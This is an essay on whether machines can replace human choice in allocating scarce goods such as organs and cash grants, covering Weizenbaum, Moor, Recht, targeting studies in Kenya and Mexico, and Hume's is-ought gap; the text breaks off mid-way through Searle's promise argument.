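# Can machines replace human choice? Causal models, value judgements and the allocation of scarce goods

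## What is the argument that machines can model causes but cannot choose ends?

The argument that machines can model causes but cannot choose ends belongs to the philosophy of technology and is about as old as the electronic computer. Its proponents grant that a machine may predict the effects of different actions, perhaps better than any expert. They deny that this knowledge settles which result people should want, and most conclude that humans must make certain decisions. The argument matters most for scarce goods such as donor organs, grants and public housing, because whoever allocates them has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

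### One kidney and two patients

Suppose a surgeon has one donor kidney and two patients who need it, Ana and Ben. Ana would live another 18 years with the kidney and 10 on dialysis. Ben would live another 13 years with it and 3 without it. (These figures are invented, and a real model would give ranges.) The surgeon has to make an allocation, which is a decision about who receives a good when there is not enough for everyone.

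The four numbers come from a causal model, which describes what would change if people did something differently. Researchers write such models as equations or as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A causal model has to distinguish causation from correlation. For example, transplant patients may outlive dialysis patients partly because doctors pick the healthier ones for surgery, so the model has to separate the effect of that selection from the effect of the kidney itself. The treatment effect is the difference a good or service makes to a person, compared with going without it. For Ana it is 18 − 10 = 8 years, and for Ben it is 13 − 3 = 10 years.

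| Who receives the kidney | Years Ana lives | Years Ben lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Ben | 10 | 13 | 23 |

A surgeon who wants to maximise years of life gives the kidney to Ben, while one who wants the organ to stay in use as long as possible gives it to Ana. A surgeon who follows the order of the waiting list also gives it to Ana if she joined first. All three can accept every number in the table and still disagree, because they make different normative judgements, which are judgements about what is good, fair or ought to be done rather than what is or would be the case.

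A computer can follow any of these policies once somebody has written it as an objective function, the quantity that an algorithm must maximise or minimise. For the first surgeon, that quantity is the total in the right-hand column. She may then read the program's output and decide for herself, or she may let the output determine who gets surgery. Only the second is delegation, which means giving a system the power to make a decision rather than asking it for information.

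### Wiener and Simon on purposes

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was among the first to worry about delegating decisions to machines on a large scale. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he discussed a suggestion by a French friar, Dominique Dubarle, that a machine might one day govern a whole society. Wiener was less afraid of the machine seizing power than of a few people using it to control the rest. He also thought that people remain responsible for what they hand over to a machine. In a 1960 article in *Science* he argued that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A program that maximises total years, for example, will keep doing so in cases where the surgeon would have balked.

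Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, approached the question of ends through the theory of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he separated the factual premises of a decision from its value premises, and in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he compared reason to a gun for hire, which serves whatever goals its employer has. Simon was optimistic about computers. The philosopher James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) quotes a 1958 forecast by Simon and Allen Newell that machines would "in the visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The limit Simon described is a limit on reason, so it applies to a surgeon's reasoning as much as to a program's. If reasoning cannot produce ends, people must get theirs from some other source, and a further argument is needed to show that machines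 are cut off from it.

### Weizenbaum against McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that machines can model causes but cannot choose ends. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own words into questions. People confided in it. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that some observers hailed the program as a way to bring therapy to many more patients than the scarce professionals could see. Weizenbaum was appalled, and wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) in response.

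Weizenbaum's book is the usual source for a contrast between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes deciding as a computational activity that somebody could eventually program. Choice comes from judgement, which can include emotions and can compare unlike things without first turning both into numbers. Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in courtrooms and clinics, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). He concluded that the limits on the use of computers are ethical, "statable only in terms of oughts", and that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom as long as nobody knows how to make computers wise.

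He had at least two reasons. The first was that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to part of human life. The second was accountability. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes him writing in 1972 that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. Berry also traces the opposition of judgement and calculation to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the makers of American policy in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated". People, then, can evidently calculate where they should judge even without a computer.

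John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In a draft from March, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his view hard to pin down. The two then traded replies. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) protested that he had never set a limit on machine reasoning and that in his book he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could attain in principle. He objected to computer therapy because patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and a high cure rate would not remove that harm.

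McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, made two points that still matter. The first was that when a program gives wrong answers because someone put wrong assumptions into it, critics should blame the assumptions, not rationality. This is fair, but it doesn't settle the case of the surgeon who adds up years. Her assumption that total years are what counts is a value, so better data could not correct it, and a rival who prefers the queue cannot show her an error in the table.

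On alienness, his second point, McCarthy observed that people who can neither see nor hear experience the world very differently from others, yet develop surprisingly similar views of it. The example shows that understanding can survive a large gap in experience, though not necessarily every gap, since deaf and blind people still have human bodies and families, and know hunger and pain. McCarthy also pointed out that Weizenbaum relied on unstated values of his own. Weizenbaum had written that people could choose to have safe cars and decent housing for everyone, and McCarthy answered that this assumed a good deal about technology, economics and the definition of social justice. Elsewhere, McCarthy withdrew his claim that science is the main source of knowledge and replaced it with a narrower one about general knowledge, which he admitted did not satisfy him.

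The most useful criticism came from Angus, a sympathetic reader, who objected that Weizenbaum had explained calculation and its defects at length without ever saying what judgement consists of, which left him with "an empty faith in an undefined other". Angus supplied part of what was missing. Anyone can add apples and oranges, despite what schoolteachers say, by counting them as pieces of fruit, but no rule of arithmetic settles whether to count them that way. Similarly, adding Ana's years to Ben's assumes that a year counts the same whoever lives it. On this account, judgement decides what counts as alike before the calculation begins, although Angus gives no reason why only a human being could do this.

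### Moor's bar on basic goals

Moor's 1979 paper is calmer and more exact than either side of that quarrel. He first rejected the idea that computers never really decide anything. In a narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action, as a coin toss can. In a broad sense, it includes investigating the options and weighing them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program decided in the broad sense. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each position with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games, until it beat a champion. The objection that people decide and merely use computers to do it, Moor argued, confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the president has the power, which comes from the voters. People can give a computer power in a similar way, and when they do, they hand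 over control.

Moor thought that how well computers decide was an empirical question, and that the kind of evidence needed depends on the kind of decision. Betting on horses has clear standards, so a record of wins is enough. Grading essays has fuzzy standards, so the assessor must look at the reasons for each decision. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that advised doctors on antibiotics and could explain how it reached its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. He argued against Weizenbaum that a well-informed outsider may be a competent judge, and that a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating one. The standards for allocating the kidney are also fuzzy, because no later event will show that Ben was the right patient, even though we will learn how long he lives.

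Competence does not settle what computers should be allowed to do, and Moor tested three general prohibitions, all of which he rejected:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. This fails if computer diagnosis would save many lives.
- They should never make decisions that people make more competently. This fails for work so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of skill.
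- They should never make decisions that people cannot override. This fails if, for instance, accidents soar whenever passengers overrule a self-driving car.

The one prohibition Moor kept was that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He reasoned that people assess everything else by these standards, and that since they want computers to work for human ends, they have every reason to stop computers from changing those ends. This reason is prudential and does not depend on any shortcoming in the machine, so the great advance in machine competence since 1979 does not weaken it.

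Moor believed that we would lose little by his bar, because people seldom revise their basic goals. That looks too optimistic for scarce goods. People value both saving the most years of life and respecting the queue, and the surgeon must put one ahead of the other to place the kidney, so every organ raises a question of priorities. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, goes further and argues that values are so intertwined with computer decisions that nobody could enforce the bar. In Moor's own example of how easily the two get mixed up, a company announces that its computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Managers had already chosen the size of the cut and the seniority rule.

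### Recht and his reviewers

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, revived the argument in *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026). He traces how mathematicians from the 1940s on built a new idea of rationality from four tools. Bultheel (2026), reviewing the book for the Mathematical Association of America, lists them as optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction. An early test of optimisation was the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. A team of human "computers" spent 120 person-days on the arithmetic. Their objective function was cost, and they could not have worked out by arithmetic whether cost is the right thing to minimise when choosing food.

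Kun (2026), a programmer who writes about mathematics, reports Recht's test for when such methods fit. The goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes, even if it leaves something out. Somebody must also be able to state the problem as an optimisation. Where these conditions fail, moral values and less formal expertise should lead. Cho (2026) quotes the book's slogan, "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose," at the end of his review.

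Cho, a machine-learning researcher, accepts nearly all of this and admits that researchers in his field often substitute a flawed proxy for the real objective and then declare it perfect. He adds that they forget that the best decision on average may not be best for the individual. Kun accepts the core argument but thinks Recht blames the wrong thing, because most of the failures in the book would have been possible with pencil and paper. He also says the book leaves out cases where computers plainly do matter, such as programs that predict reoffending. Finally, he complains that Recht never explains what the other ways of knowing are, the same complaint Angus made about Weizenbaum 47 years earlier.

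According to Hedgecock's *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, Recht credits game theory with improving the distribution of medical residencies, school places and donated organs, provided that human judgement works alongside it, because priorities keep changing. This makes the slogan milder than it sounds. If doctors and patients agreed on a ranking for kidneys and kept the power to revise it, the kidney problem could pass Recht's test, and a computer might then allocate each organ without anyone choosing between Ana and Ben on the day.

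### "Choose" and "decide"

Writers do not use "decide" and "choose" consistently. Weizenbaum and Recht say that machines decide and people choose, but other writers reverse the terms. The philosopher Storrs McCall (2020), in *Decision*, holds that deliberating and then deciding sets human beings and the higher animals apart. Pope Francis, addressing the G7 leaders in June 2024, said that machines can make a technical kind of choice, but he reserved decision, made in the heart, for people. The economist Ludwig von Mises, in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, complained that "decision-making" was only a fashionable new name for choosing means.

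Here, "deciding" means selecting one option from several, by any process, and "choosing an end" means settling which outcomes count as better than others. Neither definition excludes machines. If "choosing" meant something only people do, the claim that only people can choose would be true by definition, and it would not help anyone judge whether to let a computer rank the two rows of the surgeon's table.

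### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A causal model gives, for each option, what would follow from it.
2. An allocation needs a ranking of those outcomes from better to worse.
3. Causal facts do not supply the ranking.
4. So something else must supply it.
5. That something must be human choice.

Step 1 assumes perfect forecasts, which real models don't make, but the assumption strengthens the argument, because if even perfect forecasts leave the question open, imperfect ones will too. Step 2 needs a small qualification, because the surgeon could toss a coin and rank nothing. To justify the coin toss, though, she would have to say something about fairness, which is a normative judgement. Step 3 is the claim, usually credited to David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3.

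Step 5 does not follow from step 4, which shows that causal knowledge leaves a gap but not who or what must fill it. A statute could fill it, or a custom of forgotten origin, or a ranking that a computer has estimated from a survey. A computer could also apply a ranking of its own. In *And the Word Became Mechanical*, Stephen Talbott mocks a proposed program in which one part lists possible actions, a second scores them by the program's "value system", and a third tosses a coin to break ties, while feedback from the world revises the values. Such a program would have a ranking and act on it, even though Talbott is right that its design takes the whole problem of values for granted. The objection has to be that the ranking lacks authority, which steps 1 to 4 are not enough to show.

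Step 5 is also ambiguous. It may mean that people must set the ranking, which a machine can then apply to many cases, or that a person must decide each case. Moor asks for the first and permits a good deal of delegation under it. Weizenbaum asks for the second when he writes about judges and psychiatrists.

Defences of step 5 support different conclusions. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of the reasons against torture, and so cannot be a moral agent who wrongs anybody. This argument depends on a view about machine consciousness that may or may not hold for future systems. Moor's remark that one cannot sue a computer supports the weaker claim that some person must answer for the outcome, and that person could be the official who adopted the program. Another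 defence is that people lose something when they stop choosing for themselves, however good the results.

In law, Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a version of this argument. They argue that decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are "not yet prepared" to handle and perhaps never will be. The words "not yet" make step 5 a forecast about technology, which could prove wrong. Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. A surgeon who signs whatever the program prints formally makes the final decision, but she may never have asked whether total years were the right thing to count.

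## If every effect of an allocation were known, would we know who should get it?

Step 3 of the argument holds that causal facts do not supply a ranking of outcomes. We can test this by assuming that all the causal facts are known and asking whether people could still disagree about who should get the good. Economists have done something close to this with cash grants to poor households. The gains are easy to compare because they are measured in money, and randomised trials make the estimated effects fairly credible.

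### One grant and two households

Suppose an agency has one grant to give, which would raise either household A's yearly consumption from 100 to 130 or household B's from 300 to 380. The households are the same size, and nobody disputes these (invented) figures. The agency still needs a rule for choosing between them, and several are available.

| Rule | Household A | Household B | Who gets the grant |
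|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 30 | 80 | B |
| Largest gain in square roots | 1.40 | 2.17 | B |
| Largest gain in logarithms | 0.262 | 0.236 | A |
| Greatest need | has 100 | has 300 | A |
| Lottery | even chance | even chance | either |

Logarithms favour A because they track proportional change, and A's consumption would grow by 30% against about 27% for B.

The top three rules are all social welfare functions. A social welfare function combines everyone's outcomes into one score, so it determines how much a gain to one person counts against a gain to another. Economists often write it as the sum of W(y) for households A and B, where y is a household's consumption and W rises with y. An extra unit of consumption counts the same for either household if W is a straight line, but counts more for the poorer one if W flattens as y grows, and the curvature of W determines how much more.

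A standard family of such functions is W(y) = y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), with W(y) = log y when ρ = 1. Setting ρ to 0 gives the plain sum, and setting it to 0.5 gives square roots. In this example, the grant switches from B to A when ρ rises above about 0.9. B gains two and two-thirds times as much as A, so A should get the grant only if a unit of consumption for A counts for more than two and two-thirds units for B. People who use square roots also care about inequality, but not enough to change the result. An analyst could not learn from studying the two households whether ρ should be 0.5 or 1.

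The need rule ignores gains. If the grant would raise A's consumption only from 100 to 101, comparing logarithms of consumption would favour B by a wide margin, but the need rule would still give the grant to A. This can look perverse, for instance when an agency gives business training to people who have no way of running a business. The lottery ignores both need and gains, and appeals to people who think the two households have equal claims.

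Knowing each household's gain in well-being, as well as its consumption, would not settle who should get the grant. It would add a relevant fact about people, which is that money does less for those who already have plenty of it. Some of the appeal of logarithms comes from this fact. But suppose that researchers could measure well-being, and found that the grant would lift A from 2 to 4 on their scale or B from 6 to 9. Giving it to B would produce the larger total gain, but somebody who thinks that the worse off have a stronger claim may still prefer A. People would still disagree about weights, now applied to well-being instead of consumption. Building the scale would also require decisions about what makes a life better, as do the weights that health economists use.

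Some values of ρ may still be better than others. But as with the surgeon's kidney, people who disagree about which value to use are not disagreeing about the effects.

### The poorest and the most helped in Kenya

Most anti-poverty programmes try to reach the poorest households, often with a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from things that are easy to check, such as livestock or the number of children. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the poorest are also the people whom a cash grant helps most, and what a planner should do if they are not.

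Their data come from a trial in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, made one-off grants of about $1,000, or 75% of average annual household spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly selected villages. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) describe the design in a working paper with the same title. Interviewers returned to villages with and without grants 9 to 31 months after the payments were scheduled to start, and the analysis covers 4,749 eligible households.

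Nobody can observe the same household both with and without a grant, so the team had to predict how much each would have gained from one. They used random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree splits the households repeatedly by characteristics such as size or the presence of an elderly member, until similar households are grouped together. One forest predicted consumption per person without a grant. Another, a causal forest, used splits that separate households with large treatment effects from those with small ones. Both used the same 16 characteristics, recorded before any money arrived. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, the team divided the households into five parts, classified each part with forests trained on the other four, and repeated the procedure 150 times.

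They then marked two groups, the half of the households with the lowest predicted consumption ("most deprived") and the half with the largest predicted gains ("most impacted"). Only about a quarter of the most deprived half also belonged to the most impacted half, so the choice between household A and household B arises in practice. In the published results, the grant raised yearly consumption by $405 per household among the most impacted, 64% more than the $247 among the most deprived, in dollars adjusted for local prices. But Haushofer and colleagues found in the working paper that, without the grant, the most deprived half would have consumed 45% less per person.

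The most deprived households were also smaller, with three members on average against six for the most impacted, and the person interviewed was more often a widow (36% against 12%). Dividing the gains by household size gives roughly $80 a head for the most deprived and less than $70 for the most impacted, so the most deprived gain more per person but less per household. A planner who adds up gains over people should still favour the large households, because one grant reaches twice as many people there. But the per-person result explains why an index of food security, which behaves like a per-person measure, showed no trade-off, with the most deprived gaining about as much on it as the most impacted.

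The forests were much better at finding poor households than responsive ones. The most impacted half had $283 more in assets than the most deprived half (95% confidence interval $253 to $313). The treatment effect on assets was only $34 larger for the most impacted half, with a confidence interval from $58 smaller to $123 larger.

### How redistributive a planner would have to be

The team used the function W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α to work out what a planner should do with these predictions. The function is a straight line when α is 0 and bends more as α grows. In a choice about their own money, somebody with α = 0.015 would value an even chance of $0 or $100 the same as a certain $33, while somebody with α = 0 would value it at $50. The planner has enough money for half the households and picks those whose grants add most to the total of W. The published results for consumption are as follows.

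| α | Certain sum worth as much as an even chance of $0 or $100 | Recipients from the most deprived half | Recipients from the most impacted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | $49 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | $33 | 96% | 29% |

A lottery would draw 50% of the recipients from each half. Experiments in a Nairobi laboratory put people's own caution about money at an α of about 0.001, and at that value the planner favours the poorer half only slightly more than a lottery would. With logarithms, the function that sent the grant to A, the share from the most deprived half is 43%, which is less than a lottery would give them. (The team added a constant to every household's predicted consumption for this, because logarithms cannot handle negative numbers.)

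Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". A rough calculation from the group averages supports the word "extremely". At α = 0.001, a dollar for someone at the average of the most deprived half counts about 1.5 times as much as one for someone at the average of the most impacted half. At α = 0.015, it counts more than 400 times as much.

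This shows that anti-poverty agencies have been targeting the wrong people only if they accept the criterion. The laboratory experiments measured how people gamble with their own money, and applying those results to trade-offs between different people requires a moral argument. One such argument imagines people behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know which household will be theirs and so treat other people's lives as their own possible futures. Others will object that a gambler is to blame for her own losses, but a Kenyan widow is not to blame for missing out on a grant. An agency that exists to relieve the worst hardship first can accept every estimate in the study and still keep its policy.

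The working paper also warns that targeting by effect may deepen existing inequalities. Widows and households with few working-age adults turned the grants into smaller gains, possibly because of the same barriers that keep them poor. The team suggests that a government could give cash to those who benefit most and work to remove the barriers for everyone else. I find this the paper's most useful suggestion, because it changes the planner's options and doesn't require agreement about α.

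### Predicting need or predicting benefit

Kenya is a single case, but in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) reanalysed five randomised trials: capital grants for very poor families in India, an American job training programme, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they compared targeting by predicted treatment effect with "risk-based targeting", which helps the people who would do worst without help. Agencies often predict risk because they can do so from existing records, whereas estimating effects properly takes an experiment.

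In most of the trials, unlike in Kenya, people at higher risk gained somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. In the job training trial, the average gain did not vary with risk. When the models had only the data the trials had collected, targeting by effect clearly beat targeting by risk only in the Tennessee classes. In the Indian and sore-throat trials, targeting by risk did at least as well, even for a planner who counted everyone equally.

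Sharma and Wilder then simulated much better predictions by letting the model use outcomes that no agency could know in advance. Targeting by effect now did better in all five trials. To reverse this result, a planner typically had to give a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of a person at the 25th. Part of this advantage comes from the method, because the simulated policy ranks people by much the same noisy estimates that are later used to score it. The real-data results are therefore more reliable, and they suggest that a lack of causal knowledge often matters more in practice than disagreement about weights. An agency that cares only about benefit may reasonably target need when it cannot tell who would benefit. The comparison also assumes, as Sharma and Wilder acknowledge, that only outcomes matter. Someone who thinks that vulnerability itself gives people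 a claim to help has a reason to target it directly.

### Working back from a policy to its values

An agency may serve the poorest because it cares most about them or because it believes they gain most. Official rules often leave the reason unclear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research on housing vouchers in which the priority categories mixed health needs, ties to the local community and traditional ideas about the "deserving poor", without any formal statement of what the vouchers should achieve.

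Economists can sometimes infer the missing weights from an agency's decisions. Suppose the agency with one grant knows all the figures, cares only about consumption, and gives the money to household A. It must then value a unit of consumption for A at least two and two-thirds times as much as a unit for B. If it gives the money to B, it may value the households equally, favour B, or favour A a little. Knowing the gains narrows the range of values that could explain a decision, but quite different values can still lead to the same one.

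Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, turned this reasoning into a general method. It applies to programmes that rank households and for which a trial has measured the effects. A causal forest first estimates how much each household gains in consumption, health and schooling. Each household then gets a score:

score = w × (gain in consumption + λ₁ × gain in health + λ₂ × gain in schooling + C)

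Here w is the weight on the household, which may depend on its income, size or ethnicity. The two λs are the values of health and schooling relative to consumption, and C is the value of giving the benefit regardless of its effects. The researchers search for the values of w, λ₁, λ₂ and C that best reproduce the programme's actual ranking, allowing for some random error.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor households on certain conditions. Its poverty score ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than others, according to their article *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). Indigenous households also gained much more from the money, especially in consumption. After accounting for these larger gains, *What Do Policies Value?*, their published study, finds no extra weight on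 indigenous households, and the estimate suggests slightly less weight. The ranking did imply extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households. It also implied a higher value on consumption than the households themselves placed on it, which economists call paternalism.

Liu, Ling and Lin (2026), in *Who Is Prioritized?*, applied the same approach to Dibao, China's minimum-income programme. They followed 3,102 households that received nothing from Dibao in 2017, 265 of which were receiving it in 2019. They then tested how well their model could explain who got in when they removed one consideration and let the others adjust. The model lost 33.6% of its advantage over one that scores every household equally when it could not favour lower incomes, but only 4.4% when they removed the predicted gains in food and education spending. They conclude that Dibao puts present hardship ahead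 of predictable gains.

The result for income is believable and unsurprising, since the programme's legal test is income. The result for gains is much weaker. Liu and colleagues had no randomised trial, and when they checked their predictions in counties left out of the training data, the predictions did slightly worse than assuming the same effect for everyone. Local officials could hardly have followed gains that the researchers could not predict. We still do not know what officials would do if they knew the gains.

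### Why implied values are not yet good values

This method finds weights that would justify a ranking, which may not be the weights that the people who made the ranking had in mind. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policymaker. If the analyst leaves race out of the model, the bias may show up as a preference about income, because income and race are correlated. The analyst also chooses which outcomes to include, and the method assigns no value to any others.

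Even a perfect reconstruction would only describe the values behind past allocations, without showing that they were right. If a housing office gave every flat to its employees' cousins, the method would accurately report a very high weight on cousins, but no one would take that as a reason to continue. The same is true of values that a program infers from an individual's choices, since people can choose badly by their own standards.

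Björkegren and colleagues compared PROGRESA's implied values with the views of Mexican residents they surveyed in 2023. The two largely matched, except that respondents favoured indigenous households and the implied values did not. That difference is a good reason to reopen public debate about whether to favour indigenous households, but the survey can't settle the question, because a majority's preferences about a minority may be unfair, and because somebody has to decide whether residents, recipients or taxpayers should have the say. The method's main merit is that it gives critics a precise claim to argue about. For example, anyone who accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism would have to explain why indigenous households' larger gains do not account for their place in the ranking.

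### What knowing the effects is good for

Causal knowledge can rule options out. Suppose a contractor offers to deliver the grant to household A for a fee that would leave A with 115 instead of 130, and B no better off. The offer is worse by the plain sum, by the logarithms and by concern for the poorest, so we can reject it without settling ρ. Björkegren and colleagues do this on a larger scale for PROGRESA. They map the average consumption, sick days and missed school days that different allocations would produce, and find the frontier, where no outcome can improve unless another gets worse. An allocation short of the frontier is a poor choice for anyone who cares about those averages, however they weight them.

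Choosing between allocations on the frontier requires a value judgement, and the resulting priorities can be surprising. In the 2022 analysis, a policymaker who cared only about schooling would have prioritised richer households, and one who cared only about health would have prioritised indigenous ones.

Bad estimates can hide such choices. When the Kenyan team replaced the forests with ordinary regression, the regression predicted that the best group of recipients for a mildly redistributive planner would gain $815 each. They gained $346, less than the $439 gained by the group the forests selected. A planner who trusted the regression would have believed that the same grants could reach very poor households and have very large effects.

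Good estimates also show how much we give up by acting on each value. Giving the grant to household A means giving up 50 units of total consumption. In Kenya, moving a grant from an average household in the most impacted half to an average one in the most deprived half reduces the gain in consumption by about $158. Someone who had always said that need comes first may see that figure and decide that the loss is well worth accepting, or that need should come first only up to a point.

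## Can a conclusion about what ought to be done follow from facts alone?

Step 3 is the claim that even flawless reasoning could not derive a ranking from the effects of a grant alone. People who agree about every effect can still disagree about who should get the grant, but their disagreement does not prove step 3, because some of them might be reasoning badly, as people do in arithmetic. Philosophers have argued about the claim since the eighteenth century, and logicians have now proved a version of it.

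### Hume's complaint

The idea comes from one paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), at the end of the section "Moral distinctions not derived from reason". Hume complained that writers on morality begin with ordinary "is" and "is not" statements about God or human affairs, then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. He found it "altogether inconceivable" that this new relation could be deduced from relations so different from it, and he asked the writers to explain the step.

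A surgeon takes the same step if she argues that Ben would gain ten years from the kidney and Ana only eight, so she ought to give it to Ben. She has left out the premise that she ought to give the kidney to whoever would gain the most years. Once she adds it, her argument is valid, but now one of her premises is about what ought to be done.

Readers have found much more than this in Hume's paragraph. Some take him to mean that moral judgements only express feelings and are neither true nor false. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Charles Pigden (1989) argues that the point is purely logical and that people who believe in moral facts can accept it too, since a valid deduction only brings out what its premises contain. On another reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume was explaining how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and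 vice. They need feelings of approval and disapproval to do so, but afterwards they may well reason from the causal effects of a character trait to a moral conclusion, as Hume himself often did.

Hume also held a more radical view, that reason cannot assess ends at all. He wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Herbert Simon similarly described reason as a gun for hire. People can reject Hume's view of ends and still accept that the surgeon's argument needs another premise.

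### Prior's New Zealanders

Arthur Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, produced what looked like a refutation. Prior, a logician from New Zealand, had defended Hume's thesis in a book 11 years earlier. Let p stand for "tea-drinking is common in England", q for "all New Zealanders are shot", and O for "it ought to be the case that". With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", his best-known example consists of two arguments:

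1. p, therefore p ∨ Oq.
2. ¬p and p ∨ Oq, therefore Oq.

Two valid arguments together seem to refute Hume's thesis that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone. The first starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England and concludes that either this is true or every New Zealander ought to be shot. This follows because an "or" sentence needs only one true half. The second takes that "or" sentence as a premise, adds that tea-drinking is not common in England, and concludes that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If the "or" sentence is a moral statement, the first argument draws a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the second draws a moral conclusion from two non-moral premises.

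Most people suspect that such inferences are a trick. J. M. Shorter, an early critic, called them "quite useless" to anyone deciding what to do. To conclude from "p ∨ Oq" that the shooting ought to be done, one would have to learn that tea-drinking is not common in England, which would remove the only reason for believing "p ∨ Oq". But the inferences' apparent uselessness doesn't explain what is wrong with the thesis they refute, or how to mend it.

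### Two repairs

Pigden's repair begins with hedgehogs. From the fact about tea, it follows equally well that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The moral half of Prior's conclusion is idle, since any other words of the same grammatical type could take its place. Pigden calls such words vacuous, and proves that a word cannot appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also appears in the premises. (Logical words such as "or" are an exception.)

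To prove this, suppose a valid argument has true premises and "ought" appears only in its conclusion. The premises stay true whatever "ought" means, so the conclusion must too, and we could replace "ought" with anything. In Prior's second argument, "ought" can't be replaced this way, but there it also appears in a premise.

This argument treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", but many logicians think "ought" has a logic of its own. If it is a logical truth that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, then it follows from the fact that one kidney cannot go to two patients that the surgeon is not obliged to give it to both. Pigden answers that this principle belongs to some moral systems and not to logic. Martin Luther, for example, thought that God's foreknowledge made every human act necessary, but still held that some of those acts were forbidden.

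Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a proof that allows "ought" to have its own logic. The proof uses a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal. "It ought to be the case that q" is true if q holds in every ideal world. Russell calls a sentence normative if it can be turned from true to false by changing which worlds count as ideal, while the worlds themselves stay the same. The surgeon's table of life expectancies stays true under every such change, but "The surgeon ought to give the kidney to Ben" becomes false if only the worlds in which Ana gets it count as ideal.

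Her theorem is that a normative conclusion never follows from premises that stay true under every change of ideals, unless those premises guarantee that the conclusion stays true too. Without that guarantee, there is a case where the premises are true and some change of ideals would make the conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

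The "unless" clause covers the awkward cases. As long as tea-drinking is common in England, "p ∨ Oq" stays true whatever the ideals are. And if one kidney cannot go to two patients, there is no world, and so no ideal world, in which it does. Prior's second argument fails as a counterexample for a different reason. A change of ideals can falsify its premises taken together.

An earlier theorem by Russell and Greg Restall had no such clause. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Peter Vranas (2010) objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", as it does in the usual logics of obligation. The clause allows for this, since facts about what is possible can remove an option and so limit what anyone is obliged to do. But when the kidney could go to either patient, facts that stay true however the ideals change never entail that it ought to go to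 Ben.

### Searle's promise

The most famous attempt to cross the gap uses a social institution. John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with a report of what somebody said:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay.
3. So he has placed himself under an obligation.
4. So he is under an obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

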